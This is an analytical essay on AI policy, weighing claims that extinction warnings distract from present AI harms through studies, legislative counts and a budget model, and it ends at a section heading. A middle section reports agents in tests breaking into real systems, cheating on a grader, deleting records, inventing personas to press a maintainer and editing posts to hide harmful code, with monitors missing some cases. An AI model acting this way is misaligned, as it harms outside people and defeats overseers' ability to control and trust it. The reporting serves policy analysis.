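Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

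The table gives the average change in rating among people who read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
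| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people about a quarter of a point more inclined to believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They didn't make people less inclined to believe that AI could cause immediate harms, and in the first study they made people more inclined to believe it. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

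One result does fit the distraction claim. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with a larger sample in a third study, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the third study is compatible with a small fall but not one as large as 0.42. The two studies differed, however. Only the second included Britons, and its participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in the third rated all of them. The fall in the second study was probably due to chance, but the article's title slightly overstates the results.

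*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further than the study's title and concluded from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

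Five headlines are also little exposure compared with months of news. Participants could give bias and extinction nine points each, so the ratings didn't force them to choose between the two. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which requires choosing, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. They also ran the experiments two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. People who now find loss of control more believable might react differently to the same headlines.

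### From people to institutions

A person can easily worry about two dangers at once, but a committee with ten days of hearings must either add a day or take one from another subject to spend a day on extinction. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, the experiments are therefore evidence against distraction only in individuals, and the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise is an open question.

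Grunewald made an early attempt to answer this question in a 2023 review, which looked at what had happened since extinction became a prominent topic that spring. Swoboda and colleagues relied on the review for much of their evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Google searches for most of the AI ethics organisations and advocates that Grunewald checked had held steady or increased, and the advocates were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which fund much of the work on AI's current harms, had made new grants to groups in the field. Grunewald also considered whether climate change had drawn attention away from other environmental problems, and found no clear answer.

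These indicators make a sudden collapse of interest in present harms unlikely. But they covered only a few months, and foundations often take that long to decide on a grant. Every kind of interest in AI was also growing after the release of ChatGPT, so funding for work on bias could have risen and still been lower than it would have been without the extinction warnings. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction, called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

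We can also tell little from a few grants about the research budgets of governments and companies. Few of the safety papers in Kasirzadeh and Gyevnar's review dealt with extinction, which gives some reassurance that the topic wasn't crowding out other research. But the review stopped too early to include projects that researchers started in response to the warnings of 2023.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argued that international leaders had already been distracted from present harms. They reviewed 167 papers on general-purpose models and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, including discrimination, unreliable performance and propaganda. In their view, narrow technical ideas of safety and speculation about catastrophes had dominated two diplomatic efforts of 2023, the UK's AI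 Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. They called the difference between the documented harms and the official discussion a "visibility gap".

They measured only one side of that gap, counting papers but not the hours, documents or money that governments devoted to each subject. The British summit fits their description, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one concerned effects on society. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming and not on the loss of local habitats. That is a reasonable defence of one summit, although disinformation and fraud cross borders too. The emphasis had also shifted by February 2025, when France hosted the summit and its themes included the future of work and AI in the public interest.

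Present harms can also draw attention away from one another. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that company initiatives and technical research have covered other AI risks, including discrimination, misinformation and loss of control, at the expense of threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. If this is right, people might have been slow to notice what chatbots were doing to teenagers even without extinction warnings.

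### What legislators write about

State legislatures offer better evidence than summits because several organisations have sorted state AI bills by subject. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* reports that the number of AI bills grew from fewer than 200 in 2023 to more than 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. The totals depend on what people count as an AI bill, and Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found only 260 measures by late June 2025.

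Gluck, Do and Rice's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted 1,033 of the 2025 bills by the National Conference of State Legislatures' categories. The largest categories were AI use in health (13.3%), government (12.5%), education (10.6%) and the private sector (10.5%), followed by criminal uses (8.8%). No category was devoted to extinction, loss of control or frontier models. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) grouped bills from the same source by theme and found 223 on how public bodies use and oversee AI, 113 on consumer protection, 91 on transparency and labelling, 72 on child safety, and 64 on deepfakes and biometrics.

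Bills about catastrophe could be counted under a broad category such as private-sector use, so Gluck and colleagues' own closer study of 210 bills that affect industry is more useful. In that study, 2.9% of the subject labels were for frontier and other general-purpose models, and 5.4% were for "AI safety". The "AI safety" label covers testing and whistleblower protection for AI harms of any kind, so bills aimed mainly at catastrophe were probably a smaller share than the combined 8.3%.

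The pattern continued in 2026. Legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states, and at least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category of AI legislation, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Engine lobbies for start-ups and worries about the burden of such laws, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* gives a similar number of bills. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes growing interest in chatbots, health systems and algorithmic pricing, along with closer scrutiny of the most advanced models.

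These counts are strong evidence against the version of the distraction claim in which legislators stop working on present harms. They also show that legislative attention to AI isn't fixed, since the number of bills grew about sixfold in two years, though they don't show whether catastrophic warnings caused any of that growth. But a count of bills is a poor measure of effort, because a single bill on frontier models may take up more hearings, amendments and lobbying than ten bills on deepfakes.

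State legislators may also differ from federal officials, who are closer to the national debate about superintelligence. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It recorded which of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy each document mentioned, and whether the document detailed measures against each one.

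| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competition between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
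| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Critics are right that federal documents neglect some present harms. Only two discuss measures against environmental damage in any detail. But most extinction warnings centre on an AI that pursues its own goals, and that danger appears in no more documents than environmental damage does, and in fewer than half as many as discrimination. Catastrophic misuse appears in more, if one counts mentions of dangerous capabilities and weapons. National security more plausibly competes with present harms for officials' attention than extinction does, since 415 of the 684 documents mention that sector.

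A language model classified the documents, and MIT warns that it tended to find coverage where there was little. Hung and colleagues also gave a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and their collection leaves out most general laws. This omission matters for the comparison because civil rights law already covers a good deal of discrimination, while no old law was written to address disobedient AI.

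*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an April 2026 forum post, reached a similar result by scoring 21 laws, standards and company policies from 0 to 3 on how well they dealt with each of 29 types of risk. The average was 0.64, and scores for economic and societal risks were close to zero. These are one person's judgements, but they agree with the federal counts that AI's effects on work and inequality have been neglected. Neither source shows that talk of extinction caused the neglect. Officials might have avoided these problems anyway because they are politically difficult.

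All of this evidence predates the alarm of September 2026, which was a much harder test. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported on 28 September that, despite warnings of an existential threat, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The warnings had clearly not crowded other issues out of the bills Congress could pass. But the distraction claim is partly about hearings and staff time, which Congress can spend on one subject even when it passes almost nothing.

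### A study that could settle it

Researchers could measure the effect on institutions directly by recording the hearing hours, staff and money that individual congressional committees, state legislatures and federal agencies gave to each type of risk before and after September 2026. They would need to include several earlier years, because legislatures have busy and quiet seasons and an election interrupted this one.

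The researchers would need to count hours as well as shares. Suppose a committee held 40 hours of hearings on AI in the year before the alarm, 4 on loss of control and 36 on other harms. The next year it held 60 hours, 20 on loss of control and 40 on other harms. The committee spent four more hours on other harms, but their share fell from 90% to 67%, which would look like distraction to researchers who counted only shares.

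Even that would not rule out distraction. If interest in chatbots and jobs was already growing, the committee might have spent 45 hours on other harms without the alarm, in which case the alarm took 5 hours away from them. To estimate how many hours those harms would have received without the alarm, researchers could compare committees that took up extinction with similar ones that didn't. The comparison would be imperfect, because committees choose their own subjects and because the states' lawsuits over ChatGPT drew attention to children's safety only weeks later.

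A more direct test would be to compare what committees and agencies had planned with what they did. Many had scheduled some of their autumn work before the alarm began, so their records should show whether they cancelled hearings on hiring tools to make room for superintelligence, or moved staff from fraud to loss of control. Researchers could then ask the officials who made any such changes what they would otherwise have done with the time.

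## The case for putting the worst outcome first

Even if a committee cancelled a hearing on hiring tools to discuss loss of control, it may have made the right choice. That depends on Q1, the premise that one outcome is far worse than the others and nobody can undo it. Q1 supports two arguments, one based on the size of the loss and one on its permanence.

### Expected loss

The *expected loss* from a danger is its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a 1% chance of it has an expected loss of 80 million lives. A harm certain to kill 100,000 people has an expected loss 800 times smaller. Even if the chance of extinction were only one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, eight times that of the certain harm. These figures count only people alive today, so they don't depend on how much someone values future generations.

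Policymakers also have to know how much a measure would reduce the danger. A law that lowered the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives on average, while one that left the chance at 1% would save nobody. A large expected loss is a good reason to look for measures against a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that a particular bill would work.

Deaths are a poor measure for much of this comparison, because a hiring tool that rejects qualified women kills nobody and an AI that took permanent control might leave everyone alive. Anyone who ranks these harms has to decide how much a lost job or the loss of self-government matters. People can disagree about exactly how much each one matters and still agree on which is worse.

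### Failures that nobody can learn from

Regulators usually learn from failures, as they have in aviation. The argument from irreversibility is that they could not do so with a permanent AI takeover, because no regulator could change anything afterward. A 1% annual chance of such a takeover adds up to about 40% over 50 years. On this argument, policymakers would have to act before the first failure, on less evidence than they usually demand.

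Whether people could recover from AI failures is one of the main points on which experts disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions about AI in interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast. They compare, among others, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures following each advance, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages the way a spam filter does. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a mistake in cybersecurity but not from an existential one. He compares guaranteeing the safety of a system that rewrites itself to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more.

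Yampolskiy's standard is too strict for choosing policy, since a law that halves the danger is valuable even if it doesn't guarantee safety. LeCun's argument depends on small failures coming before large ones, with enough time to respond. Koçak and colleagues traced the disagreements in the podcast's debate on existential risk mainly to forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. They found that values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the finding on existential risk is encouraging because new evidence can change a forecast more easily than a moral conviction.

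Irreversibility also affects when governments should act. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that institutions able to regulate AI well take a long time to build, so governments that wait until the dangers are unmistakable will probably miss the chance for a proportionate response. They want reporting duties, whistleblower protection and government testing capacity now, but would leave heavier rules until the need is clear. They estimate that this approach would cost taxpayers money but barely slow AI companies down.

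They also criticise the *precautionary principle*, the idea that governments should act decisively against a possible catastrophe without waiting for scientific certainty. They mainly object that it offers little guidance on what to regulate. The principle can also count against some of the measures meant to apply it. For example, a worldwide surveillance system to prevent an AI takeover might itself be impossible to dismantle, whereas legislators can let a temporary pause expire.

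### Priority without exclusivity

Even if a government accepts that the catastrophe has the largest expected loss, it doesn't follow that it should spend everything on prevention. A simple model shows why.

A government has a budget of 100. It spends x on preventing a catastrophe and 100 − x on all other AI harms. Without any spending, the other harms have an expected loss of H, and the catastrophe has an expected loss r times as large. Each unit of spending removes about 5% of whatever loss remains:

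- Remaining loss from the catastrophe = r × H × e^(−0.05x)
- Remaining loss from other harms = H × e^(−0.05(100 − x))

The total loss is lowest when one more unit of spending would reduce it by the same amount on either side. That reduction is 0.05 times the side's remaining loss, so the two remaining losses must be equal. This gives r × e^(−0.05x) = e^(−5 + 0.05x), or x = 50 + 10 ln r.

If r = 1, the government should split the budget evenly. If r = 10, about 73 should go to the catastrophe and 27 to everything else. The table compares the 73/27 split with two alternatives, with H set to 100, so the catastrophe's expected loss starts at 1,000.

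| Spent on the catastrophe | Spent on other harms | Remaining loss from the catastrophe | Remaining loss from other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| 73 | 27 | 26 | 26 | 52 |
| 100 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 107 |

Spending the whole budget on preventing the catastrophe is worse than an even split, even though the catastrophe is ten times as serious as the other harms. The last 10 units spent on the catastrophe prevent a loss of only about 4, while the first 10 units spent on other harms would prevent a loss of 39. The whole budget should go to the catastrophe only if it is at least e^5, or about 148, times as serious as the other harms.

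The value of r depends on the probability of the catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the other harms, which are certain to happen. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, r is 1 and half the budget goes to preventing it. That share rises to 73% with a 1% chance and 96% with a 10% chance. Because the catastrophe is so severe, preventing it takes priority across a wide range of probability estimates, but it gets the whole budget only at the extreme, above about 15%.

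### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that money reduces both kinds of harm equally well. If the catastrophe is harder to prevent, the best amount to spend on it can rise, although critics often argue that governments should spend less on loss of control because nobody knows how to prevent it. With r = 10, the best amount rises from 73 to about 95 if each unit removes only 1% of the remaining catastrophic loss instead of 5%, because slower progress leaves a large danger for the later units to reduce. The amount falls only when the work is nearly hopeless, for example to about 22 if each unit removes 0.01%. An advocate of spending on loss of control therefore has to show that the work does some good, though not that it is easy.

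Nobody knows r either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 100. To minimise expected loss, a government should use the average, 50.5, and spend about 89 on the catastrophe. That is well above 73, the average of the best amounts for the two cases. In this model, uncertainty about r favours spending more on the catastrophe, because underspending causes such large losses if r is high.

Bales argues that disinformation and inequality weaken society's ability to resist an AI takeover. If so, money spent on reducing them also reduces the catastrophic risk.

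Perhaps the model's most important omission is that laws don't all compete for one budget. When an employer pays to audit a hiring tool, an AI developer has no less to spend on making its tests secure. The model better describes legislators' time and the government's supply of technical experts, which are limited. But much of an AI law's cost falls on companies, and one rule on secure testing could reduce several risks. The conflict between preventing the worst outcome and dealing with other harms is therefore likely to be milder than in the model.

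### The break-ins of 2026

Until recently, most evidence about loss of control came from theory and staged experiments. In 2026, several developers and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real outside systems during tests. Together, these incidents are the best evidence so far of how a permanent loss of control might begin, though none of them was one.

The July attack on Hugging Face also shows how hard it can be to learn from a failure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission and exchanged messages with other agents. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of that discovery. They repaired the affected system and resumed testing. By 8 July agents were back on the internet, and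 within days they broke into Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to cheat on a very difficult hacking test. Many had found the answers days earlier but continued the attack because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would check how they had solved the problems. Some abandoned their own tasks to gain access and collect information for the group. This behavior matters because theorists have long predicted that AI systems with ordinary goals would seek resources and access as a means to those goals. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

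Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests, and a later search of roughly 481 million records of its models' work found no others as serious. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a simulation, but an error left them connected to the real internet. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its similarly named fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

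Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the simulation. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen no sign of such serious behaviour in its checks before release. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the case, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real.

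Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

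These cases are not a good measure of how often AI misbehaves, because the testers had told the agents to hack something, had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and had sometimes given them tasks that were impossible or seemed to be. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time instead of 80%.

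The incidents make some steps towards a loss of control more believable. Agents acted harmfully without anyone directing them to, got around restrictions, deceived people and worked together, and their developers sometimes failed to notice. None of the agents kept operating after people tried to shut them down, and none gained lasting power. People who doubt that a takeover is possible can fairly point to those missing steps, but they can no longer call the earlier ones purely theoretical.

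The incidents provide evidence both for and against the irreversibility argument. Companies improved their monitoring and security in response, which makes LeCun's hope that people can learn from small failures more plausible. But OpenAI's first repair did not prevent the larger attack, and AISI's worst case ended well partly because one person maintaining a software project read the code carefully.

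### The pace of progress

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to learn from small failures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. The evaluators spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

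METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It found no bottleneck holding progress back (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

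Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

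Faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone could reasonably believe that today's models are safe enough and that the next few years are dangerous.

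### What experts expect

Experts' estimates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. OpenAI's agents did something similar on a small scale when they attacked Hugging Face to pass a test.

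Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower change. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

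Christiano's statement is about takeover and includes no number, Hubinger's is about extinction, and Erdil's is about capability, so averaging them would be meaningless. Erdil's 20% is not an estimate of catastrophe, because an AI could surpass every expert and remain under control. All three statements are judgements by people who work on AI.

Taken as a range, the estimates do matter for policy, because they differ enough to change which problem comes first. In the example where the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as other harms, it would get at least 96% of the budget under Hubinger's figure. Under the forecasting tournaments' estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%, which covered a shorter period, it would get between about 27% and 63%.

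### The sceptical paper of November 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, by the management scholar Mohamed El Louadi, is a useful benchmark because it describes what evidence was missing just before the incidents of 2026. El Louadi divided the case for extinction risk from AI into an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and argued that nobody had observed any of the phenomena it required. El Louadi concluded that 60 years without an intelligence explosion were reason to consider a near-term catastrophe unlikely.

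No AI has yet sustained its own improvement without people, as METR's finding that AI was not yet contributing on its own to the most important parts of training indicates. But a gradual version of the process has begun, in which AI does much of the work that is speeding up research while people still direct it.

El Louadi also saw no sign that progress had accelerated. The research group Epoch AI has since found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of models trained to reason step by step. The paper's chart could hardly have shown an acceleration, because El Louadi calculated its line from the growth in computing power and a formula linking computing power to performance. The line would have stayed straight even if better research methods had made models improve faster. METR's finding that computing power doesn't explain the recent speed-up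 concerns the kind of progress the chart left out.

A second chart showed research spending growing from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year while annual gains on a standard knowledge test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi read this as diminishing returns, but the test has a maximum score, so the gains have to shrink as models approach it.

The break-ins most clearly changed the argument about misalignment. El Louadi treated models' tendency to flatter users as evidence against the danger, because it suggested that models defer too much to people. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ignored the limits their developers had set, and the agent in AISI's test deceived people who were not involved in the test. These failures were not lethal and the agents were not superintelligent, so these cases do not refute the paper's narrowest claim.

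The appeal to 60 years of experience was weak even in 2025, because for most of that time computers could not have done AI research. El Louadi did accept that the data could not rule out later acceleration. The paper's other concerns, such as job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies, don't depend on any of this.

Brookings had also advised policymakers to deal with more urgent harms first because superintelligence seemed remote, but it considered developing such systems extremely risky without more progress on alignment. Anyone who accepted that reasoning in 2025 has reason to give loss of control more weight now that developers use AI to help build its successors.

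### Three objections

Many critics consider estimates of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, object that nobody has a sound method for producing them. The budget model suggests that rough estimates may be good enough for some decisions. The best split depends on the logarithm of r, so an estimate that is ten times too high shifts only 23 units of a budget of 100. But a hundredfold error shifts 46 units, which could be the difference between spending half the budget and nearly all of it.

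Unreliable risk estimates weaken the case for some policies more than others. A government doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 10% to require secure testing, which would have been worthwhile after Hugging Face even if extinction were impossible. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up possible medical and scientific benefits, so its supporters need to be more confident about the danger.

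Another worry is that expected loss lets tiny chances of enormous harm dominate every decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of a loss a trillion times greater than all other harms would give r = 1,000, and the model would assign the whole budget to preventing it. Anyone could then redirect government policy by describing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him a vast reward.

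The usual reply is that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. Hubinger's estimate is above one in ten, and even the lowest tournament figure is one in 10,000, comparable to risks that governments regulate elsewhere. This is a good reply for anyone who trusts such estimates, but some critics don't. A government could also refuse to act on a scenario until its supporters had identified a plausible cause and observed some of the steps toward it. The incidents of 2026 would help AI takeover pass that test, which an arbitrary story about an angry alien would fail.

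If policymakers count all the people who might live in the future, the loss from extinction could be millions of times greater than any present harm, and even a small chance of it would justify spending the whole budget on prevention. But the same reasoning would apply to an engineered virus or a permanent dictatorship, so it doesn't identify a single catastrophe to plan around. Measures against one catastrophe could also increase the risk of another. For example, restricting AI to a few companies might make an AI takeover less likely but a dictatorship more likely.

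The third objection is that governments could treat loss of control as one problem among others. They could set rules for AI developers on secure testing, monitoring and shutdown, alongside the rules for banks and employers. The rules on loss of control can be strict without that risk also determining how banks identify their customers. Nothing in Q1 prevents this approach.

Some ordinary security measures also help against rogue agents. AISI advises organisations to maintain basic cybersecurity and to be careful with code from outside, which also helps protect them against human criminals. Careful review stopped the agent with the invented identities. But AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and that a more capable agent might get past such defences.

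This third objection is convincing about the form of the law, but defenders of Q1 can still argue that governments should address the worst outcome first. If legislators ranked AI harms by number of complaints, they would probably reach loss of control last, since few voters have suffered from it. But loss of control is irreversible, which is a reason to have rules for developers' tests in force before the next generation of models, while a flawed rule on hiring tools can be amended the following year.

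## Does a catastrophic scenario mobilise attention and money?

Legislators could agree that rules on loss of control should come first and still never write them. Two of the claims are about how to get such rules written: that political attention is scarce and goes to vivid threats (Q2), and that a list of separate problems will not produce action in time (Q3). Campaigners and researchers have made the catastrophe their main argument on a large scale twice, in 2023 and 2026.

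### How a problem reaches the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed US officials, lobbyists and researchers for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Experts may work on a proposal for years before anyone asks for it. A new law becomes likely during what he called a *policy window*, a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. People with a favourite proposal wait for a window, then present their idea as the answer to whatever problem is in the news. A vivid threat can therefore help open a window without determining which law passes.

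In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what opens these windows. A *focusing event* is a sudden, rare event that causes harm or suggests that greater harm may follow, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had already argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the spill. Environmental groups and legislators with existing drafts were ready to use the disaster. Birkland found that hurricanes led to less change, partly because few organised groups campaigned about them.

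Public attention also fades. In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed and expects a quick solution. People then learn how much the solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They lose interest, and their attention moves to another problem. But the agencies and programmes that governments set up during the alarm often outlast it, which gives campaigners a reason to ask for institutions while public attention is high.

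These theories partly support the claim that a catastrophic scenario mobilises attention and money, since vivid events attract attention. But extinction can't be a focusing event that prompts new laws, because nobody would be left to pass them. Campaigners therefore have to rely on forecasts or smaller incidents.

### Testing the message

Forecasts of extinction did badly in the most direct test. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four random messages and picked the strongest and weakest reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. People therefore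 had to choose between themes, which the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not require.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Nearer harms did not always score better than catastrophes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, another catastrophe, did modestly well, while people often rejected messages about inequality and mental health, which are present problems. One unpopular message about an AI therapist accounts for much of the poor score for mental health. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs,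 the most popular theme, may therefore lead to fewer petitions than their score suggests.

The survey also measured what people thought would move them, not what they later did. A ranking can't show how many people the last-placed message would move, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. People may respond differently after the break-ins of 2026.

All four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, or the think tank Centre for Future Generations. These organisations have an interest in campaigns or policy and could run the kind of campaign the paper recommends. But the authors take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of it moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to lose.

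They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations on AI. An awkward case is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing opinion and policy. They attribute its influence to the fact that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, warnings about AI could become more persuasive as people see real systems escape control.

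Campaigners might also make a distant danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about their own lives after a disaster or a policy change. One experiment, with 1,007 people, concerned cuts to science funding that left the writer waiting 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894, concerned a cyberattack on satellites. The risk felt closer to people who wrote a story than to people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in the funding experiment and 0.38 in the satellite experiment. Support for the relevant policy rose by 0.54 standard deviations in the satellite experiment but only 0.16 in the funding experiment. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but they suggest that a danger can feel closer without much changing what people want the government to do.

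### When fear leads to action

Health researchers have studied frightening messages for decades. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, frightening messages had a modest positive effect of about 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could do something about the danger, and when it recommended a one-time action.

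In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students frightening booklets about tetanus. About 28% of the students who also received a map to the health centre and help planning a visit got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who received only a booklet. A more frightening booklet made little difference.

The psychologist Kim Witte explains such results by proposing that people judge both how serious a threat is and whether they can do anything about it. People who feel helpless against a threat that seems serious may control their fear instead of the danger, by denying the threat or dismissing the person who warns them. Tannenbaum and colleagues support only part of this account, because they found that messages without a remedy were less effective but didn't generally backfire.

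Extinction warnings often offer few remedies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as TheWrap reports. Readers who believe this can't protect themselves as they could by getting vaccinated against a disease, and can only hope to influence a government or company. Research on warnings suggests that they will do more if they come with a specific bill to support, though most of it concerns personal health and may not predict how voters or legislators behave.

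### The first surge and its decline

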